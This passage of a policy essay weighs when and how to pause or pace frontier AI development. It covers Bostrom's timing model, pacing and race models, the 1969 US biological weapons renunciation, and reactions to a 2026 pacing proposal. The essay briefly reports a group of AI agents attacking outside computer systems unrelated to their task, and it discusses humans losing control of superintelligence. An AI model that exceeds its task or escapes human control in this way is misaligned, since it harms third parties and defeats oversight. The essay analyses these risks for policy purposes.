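He considers three ways a pause could happen. A leading developer could pause until a rival catches up, which he finds relatively attractive because no government has to enforce it and it ends by itself. But he says any lead is currently a few months, much shorter than the pause his model recommends. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might also last too long. An international prohibition could reduce the danger from military exemptions and rival countries, but it would need strict enforcement and might become permanent. He is more hopeful about a limited agreement in which the United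 States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check compliance.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Most are countervailing risks in Graham and Wiener's sense.

A pause could shift AI development to less safe settings. Work might continue in secret, in less cooperative states, or in military programmes if the pause exempts national security. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could intensify the race by drawing governments' attention to the technology's importance.

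Danger could also build up during the pause. The world would remain exposed to existing AI systems, and to other threats that better AI might have reduced. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, and people would have had less practice with weaker systems. In an extreme case, dangerous models would eventually run on ordinary consumer hardware. A pause might also cause a recession, which could make people more hostile to one another.

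Other items on the list are political. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one they need. If campaigners warn of a catastrophe that doesn't happen, people may ignore them next time. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and the subject might become too polarised for careful policy. AI companies might respond by playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside.

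Finally, the rules might lead companies to fill in forms instead of reducing risk. The apparatus needed to enforce a pause could also make governments more totalitarian, and a temporary measure could turn into a permanent ban.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are or include them in his calculations of the best launch date. They also can't all happen, because governments can't both ignore the call for a pause and make the pause permanent. Many of them are reasons to design a pause carefully. He mentions a couple of helpful side effects, such as more money for safety research, but he has no matching list of ways hurrying could backfire. For instance, a race to reach AGI sooner might destroy the trust that rivals would need to pause at the end.

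### Whose lives count, and who decides

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the apparent support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects that the paper considers only people alive today. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability, because Bostrom can say he merely worked out what one moral view implies while policymakers read the paper as advice.

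In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately. He does not claim that it is correct. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. One critic replies that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people now alive went on to lead happy lives. Both descriptions seem right. Most people care somewhat about future generations, but much less than about their families.

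Even a little concern for future generations makes the optimal wait much longer. Another reader rebuilt the model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, people who care only about their own life expectancy would wait eight months, while those willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years. The longer wait reduces their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and, by Bostrom's formula, lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

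Häggström's other main objection is about consent. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient accepts the risk of an operation for himself, while launching a superintelligence would also impose the risk on people who had refused it.

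In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom says that analysing a choice is different from making it. An adviser can explain the risks of surgery and leave the decision to the patient. This reply defends the analysis, but it doesn't identify anyone who could legitimately consent for humanity, and Bostrom expects the actual decision to come from less than ideal processes.

Consent matters all the more because people's interests conflict. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year. Under the simplified rule, a very sick person with a 10% yearly chance of dying would want to launch immediately, while someone with a 0.5% chance would want to wait more than 23 years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor would favour an earlier launch. He doesn't think concern for relatives changes much overall, because people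 love their grandparents as well as their grandchildren.

### The promised lifespan and the 97% threshold

Some readers objected that 1,400 years was an arbitrary number. Bostrom agrees that he chose it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that launching could raise life expectancy even at a high risk. If his formula uses 14,000 years instead, with a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait shortens only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. Even an infinitely long life would not justify launching at once in this case, because waiting would improve the odds of getting it. But if superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the wait would be more than 19 years.

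A related objection is that superintelligence may not be the only route to a long life. Medical research, perhaps with help from weaker AI, might slow ageing, and some readers hope that people frozen after death could be revived later. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify waiting longer. If AGI is available now with a 50% risk of catastrophe, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate first falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds. With a lower discount rate, it rises to about 15 years. He thinks freezing faces major social obstacles, since hardly anyone chooses it. But he gives no probability for any of these alternatives, and he assumes in his main tables that the death rate won't improve before launch. A reader who expects major progress against ageing in the next 20 years would therefore favour longer waits than those tables give.

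Bostrom says the 97% figure shows only that life expectancy would rise under the given assumptions, and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, so the figure should not be read as a permitted level of risk. This is a fair defence of the formula. But in a footnote, he allows the risk of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of humanity that would die. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people, and gave the other 4% another 1,400 years each, would therefore pass the test too. Hardly anyone would approve of that. A defender could say that the certain killing is worse than an equal risk to everyone because it is so unequal, or because someone chooses to inflict it. Either answer implies that average life expectancy is not enough to decide whether a launch is acceptable.

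### Counting future generations

For someone who counts future generations, the main reason to launch sooner is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, might destroy humanity first. Individual deaths are no longer the main harm from delay, because other people will be born.

Suppose this chance is 0.1% a year and use it as m in the simplified rule. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, the launch should wait 39 years, until the risk has fallen to about 1%. The wait is 11 years if the rate is 50%, and 170 years if it is 1%. Slow safety progress is therefore a reason for existing people to launch at once, but a reason for anyone who cares mainly about the long future to wait for generations.

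Bostrom had earlier argued for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He acknowledged that every second of delay in settling space wastes resources that could support an enormous number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of those resources, while extinction wastes all of them. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The paper doesn't contradict his later one, because the two count different people. But the 2003 argument gives the 170,000 daily deaths almost no weight, which many people find as objectionable as ignoring future generations.

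Even a patient view can accept some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching with the background danger of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who cared mainly about their own survival would accept more risk. Binder's worrying conclusion is that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the risk of extinction, because such people might then launch sooner.

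Delay could also increase the risk of catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) argues that faster technological development may lower the total chance of catastrophe, even if it raises the danger in the short run, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. The argument concerns acceleration across the whole economy. It fails if policy is bad enough or if the acceleration itself creates much of the danger, as many people fear a race to build superintelligence would.

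The economist Charles Jones treats AI's danger as something that accumulates with use, instead of a single launch. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction in any given year. In his main example, AI produces growth of 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%. The answer depends on how much people value getting richer:

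- If every doubling of income is worth the same, society should use the AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise about 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three.
- If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%.

A technical assumption about the value of money thus determines whether the policy is reckless or cautious. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner would tolerate far more risk if AI also reduced death rates. People who already have plenty of possessions may have little use for more, but they would still like to live longer. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medical benefits than on economic growth.

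### When nobody knows how fast safety research works

Most of these calculations depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can guarantee without knowing this rate. Supporters of pacing want to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and to keep the delay short enough that a rival does not catch up. If safety research turns out to be unproductive, a regulator cannot guarantee both.

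Gan's numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. Gan caps the risk at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and allows a delay of 12 months. The argument then runs as follows:

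1. Without any new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Researchers must therefore halve its danger almost six times.
2. If safety research is as productive as the example implies, and gets all of a company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole job takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months in total, the original 18 plus 12.
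4. Since 17.2 is about 57% of 30, the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

This is a minimum, because it leaves no computing power for building the final model. In Gan's practical plan, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development then needs only one-eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

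Customers get no service for the first two and a half years and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as the example implies, a version with seven and a half months of initial research reduces that loss to about 4%. Gan does not convert these losses into deaths, so someone who expects AI to bring rapid medical progress could object that the plan leaves out the largest forgone benefit.

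The required productivity is high by Bostrom's standards. In Gan's example, ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of the later danger each month, or about 64% a year. Research at half that productivity would still remove about 40% a year but would be too slow to keep both promises. The 64% is an estimate that Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's judgment that safety rules could cut the risk to 40%, and Gan had to assume that those rules were equivalent to a 12-month pause. The 75% risk estimate is also much higher than many others, including the medians of 5% to 10% reported in surveys of AI researchers.

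Gan would do the intensive safety work first, while Bostrom would hurry to AGI and then pause. They disagree largely because Gan's main example assumes that what researchers learn from weaker models will protect people from stronger ones. If much of that knowledge becomes obsolete, Gan's guarantee requires more productive research, and Bostrom's late pause looks better. But a late pause does nothing about dangers that arise before it begins. Gan finds that if development runs at full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in its last three months, so a company that waited too long to pause would have little time to notice its mistake.

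## Biological weapons: one state's restraint while a rival carried on

A pause that gives safety researchers more time also gives rivals time to catch up. Whether that makes the pause a mistake depends on more than the rival's existence. Restraint raises the total risk when

**added chance that the rival leads × extra harm if it does > risk that restraint removes**

Suppose a country is ahead in developing a dangerous technology. Its version carries a 10% risk of disaster if it hurries and 5% if it takes care, while a rival's version carries 20%. If the country hurries, the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first, and the total risk is 11%. If taking care raises the rival's chance to 30%, the total falls to 9.5%, but if it raises that chance to 50%, the total rises to 12.5%. Restraint therefore reduces the total risk only if the rival's chance of finishing first stays below 40%.

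Restraint backfires only if the rival carries on, can catch up, and is less careful. In the example, if the rival were only as dangerous as the hurrying country, restraint would not be harmful even if the rival were certain to win. The rival's lead must also cause harm that would not have happened otherwise. The clearest historical test is the American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969, because the Soviet Union carried on.

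### Why the United States stopped

The United States had run a biological weapons programme since 1943. In October 1969 the National Security Council staff summarised a review of it for President Nixon's advisers. The weapons were cheap, and a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict or confine their effects. They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They were also poor weapons for retaliation, since the victims might not realise for some time that they had been attacked, or know who was responsible, and a counterattack would take time to make anyone ill. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full arsenal.

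Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, had another reason for restraint. When he visited the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, an officer told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he soon realised the United States did not want anyone to introduce a "super cheap strategic weapon", because it was better off if only rich countries could afford mass destruction. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (1966), he had already argued that chemical and biological weapons were still expensive but would become cheap once somebody had done the pioneering work, which implied that American research was helping future enemies.

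Nixon's decision, recorded in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. It limited research to defence, though scientists could still study offensive uses where defence required it. It also required the Central Intelligence Agency to keep monitoring other countries' programmes.

Under the same memorandum, the United States kept chemical weapons as a deterrent. Nixon's advisers believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons, at least in Europe, and that they might be useful on a battlefield. The 1969 decision is therefore a fairly mild test of restraint, because the United States considered the biological weapons it gave up nearly useless.

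Nixon also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments began signing it in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but does not provide for inspections. Britain had wanted some means of investigation, but the United States and the Soviet Union left it out. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

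### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet Union secretly decided to expand its programme before it signed the convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Because the official records are closed, he relies largely on defectors, memoirs, and interviews with scientists from the programme's civilian branch, who knew what their laboratories had made but had no knowledge of the Politburo's discussions.

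The earlier Soviet programme, which began in 1928, used germs found in nature, while the new one used genetic engineering to make them deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed as a civilian biotechnology organisation. Zilinskas lists 15 agents that the new programme turned into weapons, including smallpox, plague, anthrax and the Marburg virus, and four diseases of livestock. He calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated in the world.

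The Soviet program also endangered Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, but American intelligence officers suspected otherwise. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects their declassified reports.

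The West had only suspicions, however, and little idea of the programme's size until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal Soviet documents on what followed. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all previous denials, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the idea.

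In May the American and British ambassadors protested formally. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme, which Hoffman takes as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to foreigners. In August the foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart still included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Russia has since gone back to denying it, and its military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders.

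### Whether Soviet leaders believed the renunciation

Soviet leaders may have known that the Americans had stopped and exploited their restraint, or they may have wrongly believed that the Americans were cheating and continued what they took to be an arms race.

At mandatory briefings, KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some scientists found this crude propaganda, but others may have believed it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that the most senior intelligence officials must have known that the United States had stopped, since they had access to the raw reports. But military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities to help generals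 get money, and lower-level decision-makers had no way to check its claims.

The United States had made the problem worse. In the late 1960s American intelligence used double agents, among them the Soviet military intelligence officer Dmitri Polyakov, to pass Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov’s Run*, asks whether this deception was too clever. American officials ended it once arms control talks were under way, but they could hardly tell Moscow which reports were false. The reports gave Moscow reason to doubt a public renunciation.

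Soviet leaders also had motives that had little to do with American restraint. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics, which Stalin and his successor had crippled by backing the fraudulent theories of Trofim Lysenko. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The armed forces tended to copy any new Western technology, and generals worried about war with China as well as with the United States.

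Some Soviet officers opposed the programme, which had produced little in the late 1960s. Like Nixon's advisers, they thought nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary. The high command reportedly considered closing the programme, and Zilinskas suggests that the American decision may have strengthened the opponents' case. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, probably answered them by claiming that the Americans had merely moved their work to universities and private companies. That claim would have been much harder to sustain if the Soviets could have verified the American renunciation, though Ovchinnikov would still have wanted his laboratories.

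### Exploited, but at what cost?

Three of the conditions for restraint to backfire clearly held. The Soviet Union kept its weapons program going, it overtook the United States, and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk suggests that it was careless. The treaty also made secrecy more valuable, because countries that thought the weapons were banned had less reason to prepare for them. Soviet planners could hope to surprise an enemy with diseases its doctors could not treat.

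It is much less clear that the Soviet lead mattered. The United States could still answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and its own germ weapons would have added little to that threat. Former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg, as an educated guess, that the weapons might have been meant for use against the survivors of a nuclear war, or against China's huge army and population. Soviet efforts to put germs on intercontinental missiles seem to have failed, and slow bombers would have had trouble reaching American cities, at least while air defences were working.

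Ignorance was the more serious problem for the United States. Doctors and soldiers were unprepared for antibiotic-resistant plague because hardly anyone in the West knew that Soviet scientists were trying to make it. American weapons scientists might have realised sooner what genetic engineering made possible if they had kept their jobs. But Nixon's order allowed defensive research, including the study of offensive methods, so the United States could have prepared better without rebuilding its arsenal.

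Restraint also had benefits that are harder to measure. It removed the danger of accidents and thefts from the American programme and, if Meselson was right, slowed the spread of cheap methods. It also helped to establish a rule that more than 180 countries have now accepted, though that number overstates the effect because many of them never wanted biological weapons. Iraq and South Africa still ran secret programmes in the 1980s. The rule's clearest effect on the Soviet Union was that its leaders had to hide their programme, though they did not end it. A secret arsenal could not serve as a deterrent, and the lie became an embarrassment to Gorbachev and Yeltsin.

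The United States probably lost little by giving up biological weapons, but that judgment depends heavily on nuclear deterrence and on the weapons' limited usefulness. It may not hold for a technology that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, consider that harder case. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. The model works like this:

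1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu). It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

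When µ is small, differences in capability are small too, so a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. When µ is large, ability mostly decides the race. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the result is

**risk of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)**

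or zero if µ is at least *e* × *n*.

With two teams, and *e* and µ both equal to 1, the formula gives a 50% risk, and each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. They stop there because a further small cut brings no net gain. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, and winning is worth 0.5, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one point more likely, so it also loses 0.005.

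The paper has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams instead of two | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

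Less enmity between teams makes everyone safer, because a team that can tolerate a rival's success has less reason to take risks. Having fewer teams usually helps too, so Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers, joint projects and agreements. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is large. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

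Information increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will do the same to stay in front. This complicates efforts to build trust by sharing information, although sharing may also reduce enmity.

The model gives some support to advocates of racing. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster, while one that is 0.9 ahead runs a 10% risk. But a large lead reduces the risk only if the leader uses it to take precautions instead of racing to extend it.

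The paper does not examine a team that restrains itself alone, but its assumptions make the result easy to work out. Return to the two teams with a 50% risk and no knowledge of capability, and suppose one of them commits itself to complete safety:

- If the rival **believes** this, it no longer has to gamble so much to win. Its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. It wins two-thirds of the time, and the total risk falls to 12%.
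- If the rival **does not believe** it and stays at 0.5, the rival wins 88% of the time. The total risk falls only to 44%.
- If the rival would take **no precautions** whatever happened, it is certain to win, and disaster is certain too. Had the first team stayed at 0.5, there would have been a 6% chance of avoiding disaster.

One-sided restraint can help a great deal, even when it gives the rival the lead, if the rival believes the restraint is real and wants to avoid a disaster. The false reports that Polyakov passed to Moscow would have been especially harmful in such a race. If the rival is reckless, however, restraint makes a bad situation slightly worse, which is consistent with the rival objection.

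The model is very simple, with one winner, one kind of disaster and teams that dislike one another equally. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* points out that developers already have some reason to make AI safe, because an unsafe system may not work well in the real world. That would weaken the incentive to neglect safety, but only for faults that show up before a disaster.

### How AI differs

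Nixon could give up biological weapons without losing much because his advisers saw little use for them, and the American nuclear arsenal made a rival's lead in them unimportant. AI is commercially valuable, and armies want it too. A country that stopped developing it would forgo medicines and income as well as weapons, and would have no equivalent arsenal to offset a rival's lead. The objection that a rival will carry on is therefore stronger for AI than it was for biological weapons, whether the rival is another company or, as in most American arguments, China.

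Restraint is also harder to organise for AI. The American weapons programme belonged to the government, so the president could end it with a memorandum. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a government that wants them to slow down needs a law or an agreement that covers all of them. In the race model, each additional developer usually adds to the competitive pressure. But a company's customers, investors and employees may notice if it breaks a promise, whereas Soviet scientists had to defect to reveal that their government had broken one.

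Meselson's worry about pioneers applies fairly well to AI. Soviet weapons designers followed American work closely, and AI developers learn from one another's papers and products. If a rival advances largely by copying, a leader that slows down leaves it less to copy, so the rival may catch up without getting much further than it would have anyway. The objection that a rival will carry on is stronger when the rival can make the next discoveries by itself.

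The most important difference may be who suffers if things go wrong. A biological weapon can infect its makers, as it did at Sverdlovsk, but a government could still imagine using one against an enemy and surviving. If a developer lost control of a superintelligent system, its own country would be among the victims. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to be careful even while it was ahead, and in the model restraint works best with that kind of rival. If the government instead thought the danger was exaggerated, it would focus mainly on what it could gain, and its mistake could kill people in the country that had held back.

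## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI, and the objection that China would gain

The objection that China would gain became central to American politics in September 2026, when Dario Amodei asked his own industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and let outsiders verify that they had. He thought progress would still seem fast.

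Two things had persuaded him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

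When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes that an extra year or two of safety research, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom's argument for a late pause relies on the same idea. But the comparison with bacteria doesn't explain why the right time is now, since the models of 2028 may make today's look just as primitive, so that part of the case depends on how close the danger is.

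### The plan

Amodei set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
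2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is harder because some forms of coordination raise legal problems, presumably under the antitrust laws that stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei wants the government's help.

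Amodei accepts the objection that China would gain, and designs his plan around it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Under his plan, democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead. To protect that lead, Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

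The plan is meant to keep AI's benefits by slowing improvement without stopping it. Amodei still expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is right, a delay of a year or two could lead to a great many deaths. He doesn't estimate how many, so readers can't tell how much the delay would have to reduce risk to justify them.

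In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested five elements for a law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve AI, so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete, and would pace frontier development more generally. Federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

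Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt the last point. But its rivals would presumably carry on, so AI development as a whole would not stop.

Amodei also has a commercial interest. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that bound every company could help keep Anthropic in the lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, and both run competitors that might gain if Anthropic waited. Karpf concludes that the industry should not police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

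Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports much of the plan, objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence. Anthropic answers that a careful developer in the lead can influence others to adopt better practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company that is behind can still have some of this influence. His defence of Anthropic resembles the argument American officials make about China, that a less careful developer would otherwise take the lead.

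### What American critics said

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, responded within days. On 13 September he warned on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium was impossible "because then we will lose our edge to China", and that this would have serious consequences for national security. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes him on voluntary restraint: "If they want to slow it down, they should."

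Amodei had not proposed a moratorium. Johnson's two statements are also hard to reconcile, because a voluntary slowdown would reduce the United States' lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. His real objection seems to be to government control. But self-regulation can't easily achieve Amodei's second step if companies need legal permission to coordinate. The two men are closer on the first step than the headlines suggested, since Johnson also wanted independent auditors and more transparency from developers.

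Bessent, who leads US talks with China on AI, had argued before Amodei's essay appeared that the United States needed to stay ahead of China. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, and that "there is no day after tomorrow" if it won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). But later that month he also said the government would not shield AI laboratories from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

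President Trump, whose administration has made American dominance in AI a goal, rejected the slowdown more bluntly. Two days after the executives' appeal, he told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also insisted on keeping the lead over China (CNA 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*). His denial of the danger matters more to his position than anything he said about China, because if the predicted disasters are imaginary, there is no target risk and even a short delay is a waste.

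The commentator Elliot Leavy argued that there are two ways to win, by publishing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds or by reaching superintelligence first. He thought Amodei's plan threatened both. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a rule requiring that ability would in effect forbid open release. He noted that China already leads in open models and that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

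Leavy identifies a plausible countervailing risk in his argument about open models. If American companies stopped releasing them, some users would switch to Chinese ones, over which American evaluators have no authority. Legislators could avoid most of this risk by applying the rules only to models near the frontier. In his second argument, Leavy assumes that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins, which is true only if they can control it.

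### The Chinese response

Chinese commentators saw little difference between those who wanted to slow down and those who refused. Qi (2026) collected their views in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* for the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said American companies wanted everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Li Yong, a researcher at a trade association, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering" and called for open and inclusive development.

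These speakers have a national interest in ending American chip controls, and Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down was a guess. But they had grounds for suspicion, because Amodei said that pacing should preserve the American lead and, in the same essay, asked for tighter restrictions on China. This makes the plan a poor opening offer to Beijing, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented, since a person can want to slow down for safety and also want to stay ahead.

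In the race model, a team's restraint helps most when its rival believes the restraint is real. A country that says it is slowing down while trying to cut off its rival's supply of chips gives the rival a reason to suspect a trick, much as Soviet officers suspected one in 1969. Embedded evaluators might help if China trusted them, but China would probably have to take part in choosing them.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China, presumably by holding back Chinese AI development, to encourage a mutual deal. Anthropic has argued that a strong American lead makes safety talks with China more likely to succeed. Both may be partly right, since China has a reason to negotiate when the American lead is large but would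 also have a reason to cheat on an agreement that made that lead permanent.

### How much time the lead could buy

For the objection to succeed, China has to carry on, be able to catch up, be less careful, and do harm with its lead that would not have happened otherwise. Whether it can catch up depends on how fast each country's laboratories can work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks whether the United States can afford it. His answer is that it probably can, because its main advantage is in computing capacity and only secondarily in how advanced its models are. The argument runs like this:

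1. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing capacity as China.
2. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The ratio is lower than the national one presumably because more American companies share the total.
3. More capacity lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. But some experiments must wait for the results of others, so research does not speed up in proportion. An advantage of 3.5 times in computing gives research that is about 1.9 times as fast, if the two laboratories' models are equally capable.
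4. An American laboratory can therefore give up some of its speed without falling behind.

These figures roughly fit a simple rule:

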